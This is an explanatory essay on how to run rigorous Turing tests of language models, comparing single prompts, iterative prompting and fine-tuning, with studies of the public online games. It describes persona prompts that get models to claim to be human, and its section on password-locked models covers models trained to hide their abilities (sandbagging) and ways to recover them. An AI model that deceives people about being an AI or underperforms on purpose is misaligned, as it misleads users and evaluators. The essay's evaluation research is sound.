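# How to run a serious Turing test of a language model: one prompt, repeated prompting and fine-tuning compared

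## The Turing test and what can be changed in the system that takes it

The Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, checks whether a machine can pass for a human in a typed conversation. A person, the interrogator, exchanges messages with one or more hidden partners, the witnesses, and then decides whether each is a human or a machine. For decades the machines were programs that people wrote by hand. Today they are mostly large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The same model talks in very different ways depending on how people set it up, so the test always measures the model and its set-up together.

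### Turing's criterion and his prediction

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman and questions both to work out which is which, ideally by teleprinter so that they can't be identified by voice. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help, probably best by telling the truth. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before.

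That comparison is his criterion. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, spells it out: the machine does well enough if it fools the interrogator no less often than the man did. Jack Copeland, who wrote an introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, insists on the same point against a biographer who had called the man-woman game a red herring. It is part of the scoring. If men fool interrogators in 40 games out of 100, the machine has to manage 40; if men manage only 15, so must the machine. Turing gave no figure because the figure has to come from playing the first game. (A few scholars think the machine must pass for a woman in particular. Copeland finds this unlikely, since Turing elsewhere has the machine pretend to be a man.)

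The numbers that people usually quote come from a different passage. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) is among the papers that separate this forecast about computing around the year 2000 from the criterion. The distinction makes sense because an interrogator who is right 70 per cent of the time is still doing much better than chance.

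People have often confused Turing's test with his forecast. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33 per cent of the judges at a competition, and some people claimed it had passed the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* rejects these claims because the trial was very small, and because the percentage, the length of the conversation and the number of exchanges are adjustable parameters of the test that Turing fixed only in his forecast. Turing was also much less optimistic about a harder version in which no questions were barred. In a 1952 BBC discussion, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance at it, as Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

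The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three standards in use for "passing": meeting the figure in Turing's forecast, doing better than chance at convincing the interrogator, and matching the man in the man-woman game. A machine that interrogators mistake for the human in 35 games out of 100 meets the first standard but not the second. Whether it meets the third depends on results from the man-woman game, which perhaps nobody has played.

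### One witness or two

Turing's 1950 game is a three-party test. The interrogator talks to a human and a machine at the same time and then decides which one is the human. The usual score is the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human.

In the two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is human or machine. Turing also described a similar test in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), the BBC discussion just mentioned. Each member of a jury questions one hidden player at a time, sometimes a real man, and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury. The score in the two-party test is the pass rate, the share of games in which interrogators judge a given witness to be human. Human witnesses have a pass rate too, and it matters a lot. The format is popular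 because the experimenter doesn't need two people online for every game against a machine.

A score of 50 per cent means different things in the two formats. Suppose an interrogator in a three-party test ignores the conversations and chooses the witness on the left with probability *b*. If the software puts the machine on the left in half the games, the machine's win rate is ½*b* + ½(1 − *b*), which is ½ whatever *b* is. In this format, "chance" therefore means the 50 per cent win rate a machine gets when the interrogator has learned nothing from the conversations.

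If the same lazy interrogator runs a two-party test and says "human" with probability *q*, the machine's pass rate is *q*. It could be 10 per cent or 90 per cent, and nothing in the format pulls it towards 50. Turing saw one form of this problem in 1952, when he warned that jurors might answer "machine" every time, without proper consideration, to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled.

A two-party pass rate needs to be compared with the pass rate of real people under the same conditions. In a public online test, Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that interrogators judged human witnesses to be human in only 66 per cent of games. Some players seem to have assumed that few humans were online, and some human witnesses pretended to be bots for fun. A machine would therefore need a pass rate of 66 per cent to tie with humans in that setting. If its pass rate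 were 50 per cent, interrogators who met equal numbers of humans and of this machine would be right about 66 per cent of the humans and 50 per cent of the machines, or 58 per cent overall, so they could tell the difference, though not very well.

Jones and Bergen object that the human rate is an unfair standard because the machine has to deceive, while the human only has to be honest. This is a fair complaint about what the test demands, but it doesn't make 50 per cent a meaningful number in the two-party format.

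The three-party test is probably also harder for the machine. Jones and Bergen (2025) give two reasons in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The interrogator can compare the machine directly with a real person rather than an imagined one, and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine.

### Why a chatbot from the 1960s takes part

The claim that interrogators cannot tell a machine from a human is hard to support, because they may fail to find a difference that exists. If bored interrogators in a three-party test choose at random, any system will have a win rate of 50 per cent, even one that types nothing.

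Interrogators may fail to pick out the human because they are bored, so experimenters add a witness that attentive people should recognize as a machine. Psychologists call this a manipulation check. The common choice is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user types and filling in stock replies. If interrogators reliably tell the human from ELIZA but not from a language model, boredom no longer explains the failure.

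ELIZA's reputation for fooling people doesn't make it a poor choice, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, fooling a casual user is different from surviving questions from someone who knows that a machine is taking part. Even with attentive interrogators, though, ELIZA's score does not fall to zero. Those who expect a modern chatbot sometimes judge it human because it is terse and unhelpful, and some told Jones and Bergen in 2023 that it was "too bad" to be a current AI. ELIZA is also a rough check on interrogators, since those who catch it can detect a large difference between a machine and a person but might still miss a small one.

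### The layers of the system

Turing took it for granted that somebody would prepare the machine for the game. In a sample exchange in his 1950 paper, the questioner asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. His final version of the question in the paper is whether a computer with enough storage and speed can play well when somebody provides it with "an appropriate programme". On the radio in 1952, he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like".

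In a language model, the counterpart of that programme consists of layers, and an experimenter can change each one without changing the others.

- The model itself, which may be a base model or an assistant model. A base model has only learned to continue text. Give it "hey where are you from" and it may answer, or add a second question, or write out the rest of an imaginary chat, since any of these could come next in a document. An assistant model has had further training to reply helpfully to a user.

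- The system prompt, a text that the model receives before the conversation starts. A minimal prompt asks the model to pass as human and supplies no character or style. The one that Jones and Bergen used in 2025 has as its main instruction "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." A persona prompt adds a character, a way of writing and limits to what the character knows: theirs describes a rather introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, never ends a sentence with a full stop and mostly answers in fewer than five words.

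- Example dialogues. The experimenter can paste in real conversations for the model to imitate, for instance three chats between strangers. Wellyanto and colleagues mention earlier work that placed two hours of interview transcripts in front of a model to make it resemble the person who gave the interview.

- Facts about the date and place. A model's training stops at some date, and it has no clock or window. Somebody has to supply the news since then, a city, and the local time. Jones and Bergen gave their systems three fresh timestamps before every message: when the game began, the time now, and how much time was left.

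- The sampling temperature, a setting for how much randomness goes into the choice of words. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word; at temperature *T* the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to add up to one. If "yeah" has 0.8 and "yep" 0.2 at temperature 1, then at 0.5 they have about 0.94 and 0.06, and near zero "yeah" comes out every time.

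- The reply delay. A full sentence that arrives instantly is suspicious. In the 2025 experiments the wait was one second, plus about 0.3 seconds for each character of the reply, plus about 0.03 seconds for each character of the message before it, plus a short random pause for thinking. A 20-character reply to a 40-character question thus took a little over eight seconds.

- Fine-tuned weights. Further training can alter the model's own parameters. For example, an experimenter might train it on thousands of chat logs until "nah just woke up" is the kind of thing it writes without any instruction to be casual.

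### Prompting, fine-tuning and the habits of an assistant

The first six of these leave the model as its developer released it, and only fine-tuning changes it. A language model is in effect a very large formula that takes in text and calculates probabilities for the next word, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Prompting changes the input text but not the weights, so its effect lasts only while the prompt is there. Anyone who can write a paragraph can try a new prompt in a minute.

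Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The experimenter collects examples, such as a question and the reply that a real person typed, and checks what probability the model gave to each word of that reply. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. If the person wrote "nah" and the model gave "nah" a chance of 1 per cent, the penalty is 4.6; at 20 per cent it would be 1.6. A training program then shifts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over many examples. Afterwards the new habit remains whatever the prompt is. Fine-tuning requires data, computing power and either access to the weights or a developer who offers fine-tuning as a service.

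People sometimes feel that when a model passes with an elaborate prompt, the credit belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. Jones and Bergen call this "a distinction without a difference". They argue that ELIZA's successes likewise belong to its programmers, and that one could fine-tune a model to behave the same way without the prompt. This seems right about credit. It is also a reason to describe the set-up carefully, because the model's name alone does not identify the system that took the test.

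An assistant model starts with habits that do not suit the game. Its extra training typically uses example answers and human ratings, which reward replies that are complete, correct, polite and properly punctuated. Strangers chatting for five minutes seldom write that way. Jones and Bergen suggested in 2023 that models sound generic because they learn to produce highly likely text and because later training steers them away from controversial opinions. The models' replies may therefore be typical of people in general but unlike those of any one person. Jones and Bergen proposed testing this hypothesis on models that had not gone through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses ratings. Honesty is also a handicap, because the human in Turing's game is there to help the interrogator, and a machine that will not lie loses as soon as somebody asks whether it is a machine. Developers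 generally train assistants to answer that question truthfully.

A persona prompt works against these habits through instructions, while fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Either can take an afternoon or several months. What a pass or fail on a Turing test shows therefore depends on which of these methods the testers used and how much work they put into it.

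## Why failing with one prompt is weak evidence

Suppose a team writes one prompt for a language model, runs 200 games, and finds that interrogators almost always recognize the machine. The team has learned a lot about how the model performs with that prompt but very little about how it would perform with a different one, so a failed test is much weaker evidence than a passed one.

### Each score is a lower bound

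Keep the interrogators, the format and the time limit fixed. Let *m* be a model and *p* a way of preparing it, including every layer from the prompt to any fine-tuning. Let *s*(*m*, *p*) be the score that this pair would get over a very large number of games. The best that the model can do is then

*C*(*m*) = the maximum of *s*(*m*, *p*) over all preparations *p*.

Nobody can try every preparation, but the score from any one of them is a lower bound on the model's best, since *s*(*m*, *p*) ≤ *C*(*m*). If some prompt reaches the passing standard *t*, then *C*(*m*) ≥ *t*, and the team has built a version that passes. If the prompt falls short, *C*(*m*) could still be on either side of *t*. To conclude that the model cannot pass, the team would need every preparation to fail, including those nobody has thought of. This matters in practice because the same GPT-4 did far better in public games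 with some prompts than with others.

A pass needs confirming, because a version can pass by luck over a limited number of games. If a team tries 20 prompts, each with a true pass rate of 40 per cent, and plays 50 games with each, at least one will probably score above 50 per cent. The pass counts once the same version has passed again with new interrogators.

A failed search is still some evidence that the model has no passing version. The strength of that evidence depends on *d*, the probability that the search would have found a passing version if there was one. Someone who starts out giving a 50 per cent probability that the model has a passing version should change it to (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*) after the search fails. A single prompt written in ten minutes might have a *d* of 10 per cent, which would lower the probability from 50 to 47 per cent. A *d* of 90 per cent would lower it to 9 per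 cent.

Nobody knows the value of *d* for a real search, but it is higher when the search is large and varied. Forty rewordings of the same character sketch test little more than one does. It also helps if the team documents what it tried, so that other people can see what it missed, and if the gains have levelled off. If the best score went from 20 to 30 to 38 per cent in the last three rounds of revision, the model may have stayed below 50 only because the team stopped revising.

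A single prompt is enough if the question is whether people can recognize a chatbot exactly as its developer ships it, because the default set-up is then the right thing to test.

### Train the model, or go back to the base model?

In 2024, Martín Soto asked on the online forum LessWrong why no leading scientific journal had published a paper showing that language models pass the Turing test. He had expected senior machine-learning researchers to work with people who run experiments on humans, and he guessed that such a paper already existed but was stuck in revision. He considered it shallow to "prompt GPT4 in a certain way" and wanted the researchers to "work with the labs to actually optimize models for passing the test", without releasing the result. He still thought academics could achieve some semblance of this through prompting alone, and that it would probably pass some versions of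 the test.

One reply argued that complex fine-tuning was the wrong remedy because earlier fine-tuning had caused the problem. A previous study, which used the public chat version of GPT-4, had found that the model failed mainly because of its linguistic style, not a lack of intelligence. The commenter thought that this version couldn't fully stop sounding like an eager assistant, even when told to, and that its training had probably damaged its ability to vary its style. They added that the chat version of GPT-3.5 was known to write much worse fiction than its base model. They therefore proposed using a base model, such as the newly released Llama 3.1, with a prompt that presents the text as a transcript of a Turing test between two humans.

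This is a clever idea, because a base model doesn't need an instruction to act like a human, only a document whose next line is one a human would have typed. Software has to cut the model off at the end of its turn. The proposal is also far cheaper than a joint project with a laboratory. But nobody in the thread reported trying it, and failing with one transcript-style prompt would be just as weak evidence as failing with one persona.

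Another commenter doubted that either plan would work. They suspected that the laboratories couldn't build such a model with that generation of technology or the next, because "there are too many weird human things you'd have to get right", and thought that prompting alone was out of the question. The claim about prompting now looks wrong. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans in a classic Turing test* announced a study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2026 in which people often couldn't tell advanced models from humans, and performance dropped sharply without a persona prompt. However, the commenter had motivated judges in mind and might say that the judges in this study weren't motivated enough.

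### How large the gap is on other tasks

The formula shows only that a model's best score *could* be far above its tested score. Researchers who evaluate other abilities have measured how large this gap tends to be. They call getting a model to perform at its best "elicitation", and a low score caused by too little of it "under-elicitation".

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training, including better prompts, access to tools such as a web browser, programs that choose among several candidate answers, and fine-tuning on better data. To compare gains on unrelated tasks, they converted each gain into computing power. If a model trained with computing power *C* performs, once improved, as well as an unimproved model trained with *C′*, the compute-equivalent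 gain is *C′*/*C*. Most techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt had a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tasks, without any retraining. When a technique did need fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other people's papers, without running experiments of their own, and don't have much confidence in any single estimate. Researchers are also more likely to publish techniques that work, so the average change to a prompt surely achieves less than the published ones.

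METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran several versions of GPT-4 as agents on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or building a simple website. A program let each model take actions on a computer step by step. The base model, with an example of agent behaviour in its prompt, had a success rate of 5 per cent. The version that OpenAI had trained further and released in June 2023 reached 30 per cent with the same basic program. METR then improved the prompts, added tools, and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. These changes brought the rate to 38 per cent, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

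So an evaluator with only the base model would have missed most of what GPT-4 could do. With OpenAI's trained version, they would have missed little that METR could find. An evaluator could also easily lower performance by accident, since two open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

These results are weak evidence against the base-model proposal. METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model. Assistant training also teaches instruction-following, which helps on agent tasks, but the same training is partly a handicap in a Turing test.

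The gap may be small on tasks that developers care about. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* mentions that Claude 4 Opus scored 67 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, with only a command line, and 74 per cent with a fuller set-up. Developers train their models hard on programming, so a plain set-up already draws out most of the ability. They have much less reason to train an assistant to pass for a bored stranger, so I expect the gap to be larger there.

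The closest comparison is with persuasion, because that score also depends on how a conversation affects a person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. They then compared participants' opinions with a control group's on a 100-point scale. Their software picked the model's persuasion strategy at random for each conversation.

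With the basic prompt "Be as persuasive as you can", the model moved opinions by 8.3 points. When the prompt told it to supply facts and evidence, it moved them by 10.6 points, 27 per cent more. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. Some prompts did significantly worse than the basic one, including those for moral reframing and deep canvassing, two methods backed by research on human persuaders. A team that knew this research and wrote only one prompt could easily have chosen one of these methods and made the model look less persuasive than it is with no strategy.

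Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two kinds of further training on two open models. Fine-tuning them on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.26 points, indistinguishable from zero. The other method generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model, called a reward model, predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3, but only about 0.6 to a baseline of 9.8 for commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively. Soto's hope that optimising a model will beat prompting it is therefore reasonable but not guaranteed, since even training on thousands of good examples can add almost nothing.

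Hackenburg and colleagues estimate an effect of 15.9 points for the best combination of model, prompt and training, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Someone who tested only one average version would have seen about three-fifths of the best result. The same combination won't transfer to a Turing test, where a witness that packs its replies with facts would probably be identified as a machine.

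### Models that hide an ability

In all of these studies, the true maximum is unknown, so nobody can say how much the search missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by building models whose abilities they knew. They trained a strong model to give good answers only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, so it looks weak to anyone without the password.

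Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses on a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For example, it can ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't contain a French-English dictionary. They note that this definition makes it hard to show that a model *lacks* a capability, because a hard-to-find prompt might bring it out, which is the same reasoning as in the lower-bound argument.

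They then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password:

- Fine-tuning on good worked answers usually recovered most of the ability. On tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing a program, a single demonstration was often enough. A multiple-choice test took a few hundred.

- Fine-tuning on answers from a mediocre model left the locked model short of its known maximum, however many answers they used.

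- When they had no demonstrations and could only reward the model's own correct answers, the result depended on how often it was right to begin with. It did worse on mathematics when the model it imitated was very bad at mathematics, because there were so few correct answers to reward.

The last result is a problem for training a witness only on wins and losses, because a witness that almost never wins provides little training signal. In general, though, these experiments support the view that a model can score low with a prompt despite having high ability, and that a small amount of fine-tuning is a good way to check.

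It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary models. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden for natural reasons may be harder to bring out than the ones they hid deliberately. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that prompting and further training easily recover the hidden abilities of older models built for such tests, so a method may succeed on them because the abilities were poorly hidden. It also warns that training meant to hide an ability can destroy it instead.

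Researchers have responded with harder cases. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a model whose internal representations, as well as its answers, change when the password is missing. The experimenters also write the first words of the locked model's answer for it. This technique, called prefilling, needs no training and recovers part of the hidden ability. Anyone who can control how a witness's reply begins can use it too.

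### What a serious search looks like

METR (2024) has also published guidelines for elicitation, in which evaluators improve the system on practice tasks and then run it on separate test tasks. They sort its failures into three kinds. A spurious failure has an easy fix that works nearly everywhere; METR's examples include ethical refusals and not knowing the current date. A real failure has no obvious fix. A trade-off has an easy fix that helps with some tasks but may do harm elsewhere.

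In a Turing test, a witness that refuses to claim to be human, or thinks it is still last year, fails spuriously. A witness that describes its job in the first minute and contradicts that description in the fourth may have a real limitation. An instruction to answer in fewer than five words is a trade-off, because such short answers suit small talk but look strange when the interrogator asks for a story.

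METR's evaluators keep working until they have dealt with every spurious failure they know of. They must also have dealt with either all the major types of failure, or the five most important and then found new types appearing. They then state that they know of no easy way to improve the system's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team tries to prove them wrong.

METR allows evaluators to patch a spurious failure during the final test and count the run as a success. This doesn't work in a Turing test, because nobody knows how the interrogator would have voted if the witness had not refused to answer. The team has to fix the system and play new games with new people.

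*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models, describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and current methods as inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. The checklist for researchers includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, keeping test data out of the training data, fixing obvious failures and trying every prompting technique that might help. The researchers also report negative results, partly to avoid repeating each other's work. A claim that a model can't do something needs this record, because without it readers can't tell whether the model failed after three prompts or three hundred.

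Both documents offer practical advice but don't prove that it works. METR says it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It suggests trying the procedure on a password-locked model, which would show how much of a known ability the procedure finds.

### Unlimited effort and added abilities

Under the lower-bound argument, if the maximum covers every possible preparation, no number of failures can refute the claim that some version of the model would pass, because an untried preparation might still succeed. The claim may even be true of almost any model, since a preparation could include a database of millions of human replies, or a fine-tuning run so long that the original model hardly matters. In that case, we would learn almost nothing about the model under test by establishing the claim.

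The reasonable-prompt rule excludes some of these cases, such as pasting in ready-made answers to the 500 most common questions, which is much like pasting in the dictionary. Fine-tuning is harder to judge because it can reveal an existing ability or add a new one, and you can't tell which from the final score.

The amount of training is a rough guide to whether it brought out an existing skill or taught a new one. One solved programming problem can't teach a model to program, so if a single demonstration restores most of the skill, the skill was already there. Ten thousand chat logs might well teach something new. A useful check is to give the same training to a much weaker model. If the weaker model then does equally well, the training data probably supplied most of the ability.

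Other parts of the system can add abilities too. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o by using a reward model to choose its replies. But the reward model was itself a fine-tuned GPT-4o, so the result is much stronger evidence of what the two models can do together than of what the small model could already do.

Whether an added ability should count depends on the claim. It should count if the concern is machines posing as people online, since they can use the ability to deceive people wherever it came from, but not if the question is what a model learned from its original training.

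The problem of unlimited effort has a practical solution, which is to fix a budget in advance. Let *B* stand for the people, time, money, development games and methods that a team allows itself. The claim is then about

*C*_B(*m*) = the maximum of *s*(*m*, *p*) over the preparations *p* that a team can reach within *B*.

For example, a budget might allow three people four weeks, 2,000 development games, any prompt without ready-made answers, and fine-tuning on at most 1,000 conversations. If no version passes, the team can report that it found no passing version within this budget. The claim that no passing version was within reach is stronger, and another team can refute it by finding one with the same resources. METR's guidelines imply a similar budget, since METR hopes a small, experienced team could do the work within a month.

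The team should write down its effort budget before it sees any scores. Otherwise it can stop early if it hopes the model will fail, or keep trying until the model passes. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance, and an effort budget would fit naturally into such a registration.

Even a search that has levelled off can understate a model's ability if it used only one kind of method. A month of prompting the GPT-4 base model might have levelled off well below the 30 per cent that OpenAI's further training made possible. Anyone who wants to claim that a model lacks an ability should therefore budget for both prompting and fine-tuning. They should also date the claim. *The Elicitation Game* points out that people have sometimes drawn new abilities out of models long after their release.

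## Public online games that compared many prompts

In 2023, two research teams put Turing tests on public websites where anyone could play. The games attracted so many players that the researchers could try dozens of prompts on real people, which no laboratory study of the time could do. Most of what they learned concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and has since replaced several times, so the scores are out of date. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* reports that the later GPT-4.5, given a persona prompt, was judged human 73 per cent of the time. The comparison between prompts is still useful, because the same GPT-4 did very badly with some of them and fairly well with others.

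### "Human or Not?"

The larger game came from AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that builds language models. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes its first month, when more than 1.5 million people played over 10 million games. The software paired each player with another player or a bot for a two-minute chat, after which the player guessed which it was. The two took turns writing messages of at most 100 characters, with 20 seconds for each, so a typical chat had four or five messages from each side.

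Players correctly identified their partner as a bot or a human in 68 per cent of games. They were right in 60 per cent of games with a bot and 73 per cent of games with a human. Bots were therefore judged to be human 40 per cent of the time, and humans 73 per cent.

Jannai and colleagues describe the 60 per cent as "not much higher than chance", which makes the bots sound better than they were, because the bots' pass rate was 33 points below that of humans. The overall figure of 68 per cent also depends on the share of games played against bots. The three numbers are consistent only if that share was about 38 per cent, and a higher share would have lowered the same players' overall score.

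Jannai and colleagues varied the bots to keep returning players interested and to avoid a single recognizable bot style. Each prompt gave the rules of the game and a character's name, age, job, location and some personality traits. One describes Maria, a 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who is witty and sassy, never uses capital letters, makes spelling mistakes, is bad at maths and refuses to answer factual questions. Another describes Adan, who insists that he is the other player, visiting from the future to warn of a great danger. Some prompts included the local weather and the day's headlines. The bots waited before replying, as if typing, and some left the chat when a player was offensive. The bots used several models, including GPT-4 and AI21's own Jurassic-2.

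This variety was good for the game but makes the result hard to use. Jannai and colleagues pooled the bots, so 40 per cent is an average over many characters and several models, and the best combination may have done much better. They did compare chats by what people and bots wrote in them:

- Players caught vulgar bots only 52.1 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for bots in general.

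- When somebody in the chat commented on spelling, players caught the bot 54.7 per cent of the time. Jannai and colleagues guess that players noticed a mistake and took it for a human one.

- Bots that used stock phrases of AI assistants were caught 67.9 per cent of the time.

- In chats about geopolitical conflicts, the figure was 68 per cent, perhaps because the prompts left out relevant news.

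These are useful hints for anyone writing a persona, but they don't come from experiments, because nobody assigned the topics or the rudeness at random. A bot may have sworn mostly at players who swore first, and those players may differ from the rest in other ways.

The rules of the game probably helped the bots too. Two minutes leaves little time for a second question when the first answer seems odd. Both sides were also guessing at once, so human players had to use some of that time to prove they were human. Many people also enjoyed pretending to be bots, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in messages from humans. So players who received a nonsensical reply often decided that a person was playing a joke on them.

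The game didn't include ELIZA as a check on how many players were paying attention. The enormous number of games reduces the random error to a few hundredths of a percentage point, but it doesn't solve any of these problems or remove the bias they cause.

### A site that gave better prompts more games

Jones and Bergen designed their 2023 game with some of these problems in mind. Games lasted up to five minutes, and messages were limited to 300 characters. The interrogator only asked questions and the witness only answered them. They included ELIZA as a baseline. The interrogator could stop early and give a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a reason. The site then revealed whether the witness was a human or a machine.

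Each machine witness was a combination of a model, a temperature and a prompt. Jones and Bergen tried 45 of these combinations, mostly with GPT-4, and analysed 4,730 games played by the public. The prompting was iterative, because they released prompts in batches and could read the transcripts and verdicts from one batch before writing the next.

With so many witnesses, an even split would have spent most of the games on prompts that already looked hopeless. Jones and Bergen instead let each witness's record influence how often it played. Before a game against a machine, the software drew a random number *x* between 0 and 1 for every witness, and the witness with the highest number played. The numbers came from a beta distribution, whose probability density is proportional to

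*x*^(α − 1) (1 − *x*)^(β − 1).

Here α is the number of games the witness has won and β the number it has lost, with each game weighted by the interrogator's confidence. The average draw is α/(α + β), the witness's success rate so far, so witnesses with good records tend to get high numbers. The draws vary widely after a few games and much less after many. A new prompt with a mediocre record will therefore sometimes draw a very high number and be selected again, while a prompt that has been mediocre for hundreds of games almost never will.

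Statisticians call this method Thompson sampling. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in 2 of 5. Every option starts at α = β = 1, as if it had already succeeded once and failed once. The rule picks the first option about 82 per cent of the time, the second practically never, and the third about 18 per cent of the time. The second and third have the same success rate, but the third has had so few tries that it could still turn out to be the best.

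This is a sensible way to look for a good prompt. It is a poor way to measure a bad one, for two reasons.

Bad prompts get few games, so their pass rates are less precise. In the first version of their paper, which covered 25 machine witnesses and 1,405 games, Jones and Bergen report a 6 per cent pass rate for the worst GPT-4 prompt, which is one win in 17 games. A 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from roughly 1 to 27 per cent. The best prompt in the full study had 855 games, which narrows its interval to about 46 to 53 per cent.

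The second reason is that rules of this general kind make the recorded averages too low, as Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. A prompt that is lucky at first gets more games, which bring its average back towards its true rate, but one that is unlucky at first gets hardly any more, so its average stays too low. In their smallest example, two options get one try each, and a third try goes to the one that did better, or to the first option if they tie. If both really succeed 40 per cent of the time, their recorded rates will average 35.2 and 32.8 per cent.

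So the worst prompts were probably not quite as bad as they look. The winner's score is probably too high, since picking the best performer afterwards tends to inflate its average, as Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) show in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* But the winner played 855 games, so luck is unlikely to have raised its score much.

### One model with scores from 6 to 50 per cent

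The table gives pass rates from the first version of the paper and from the full study that Jones and Bergen published in 2024. The best prompt in the full study was called Dragon.

| Witness | First version (1,405 games) | Full study (4,730 games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, worst prompt | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4, a prompt from "Human or Not?" | 19% | 21% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 41% | 50% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 22% |
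| Humans | 63% | 66% |

Imagine three teams that each test GPT-4 with a single prompt on this site.

The first team happens to write the worst prompt, and its model scores 6 per cent. ELIZA, a program from 1966, scores 22 per cent, so the team reports that one of the most advanced models is much less convincing than ELIZA. The team might add that language models are not worth pursuing for this purpose.

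The second team uses a published prompt from "Human or Not?", which seems a careful choice, and gets 21 per cent. It reports that GPT-4 does about as well as ELIZA and falls well short of the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast.

The third team wrote a prompt called Dragon and reported that GPT-4, using this prompt, convinced people it was human 50 per cent of the time. This was well above Turing's 30 per cent and more than twice ELIZA's rate, but below the rate for real people.

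All three teams tested the same model, and each could have measured its own prompt accurately. More games wouldn't have helped the second team discover Dragon. After 200 games it would have known that its prompt scored between about 15 and 27 per cent, and 2,000 games would only have narrowed that range.

The third team could easily mistake 50 per cent for GPT-4's limit. Jones and Bergen were in a similar position when they wrote the first version of their paper. Their best prompt had a pass rate of 41 per cent, and two others were close behind. They noticed that this resembled the 40 per cent in "Human or Not?" and said it could be representative of what the models of the time could do. But they had written those prompts before they had any data on how people would play, and they also thought it "very likely that much more effective prompts exist". This second guess proved right when the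 best score reached 50 per cent a few batches later, and nothing suggests that Dragon was the last improvement available.

The prompt from "Human or Not?" also shows how much a score depends on the game. The bots on that site had an average pass rate of 40 per cent, but one of their prompts passed only 21 per cent of the time on Jones and Bergen's site. It may have been one of the weaker prompts. Jones and Bergen's game also had longer conversations and an interrogator who didn't need to defend their own humanity, and both differences probably lowered the pass rate.

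### What the Dragon prompt told GPT-4 to do

Jones and Bergen reused Dragon with small changes in a later experiment, and Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, describe what it contains. It tells the model to be a young person who gives very short answers and isn't taking the game too seriously. Each of its instructions deals with something that had given machines away:

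- Not taking the game seriously. Many interrogators simply asked whether the witness was an AI. This should be an easy question to survive, since the witness can say no. But models tended to try too hard to convince the interrogator, where a person would have brushed the question off. A bored character has a reason to brush it off.

- Being very concise. Assistants write too much, and interrogators knew it. Short answers also contain fewer mistakes. Jones and Bergen think that this is partly why ELIZA did so well, because it says so little that it rarely reveals anything wrong.

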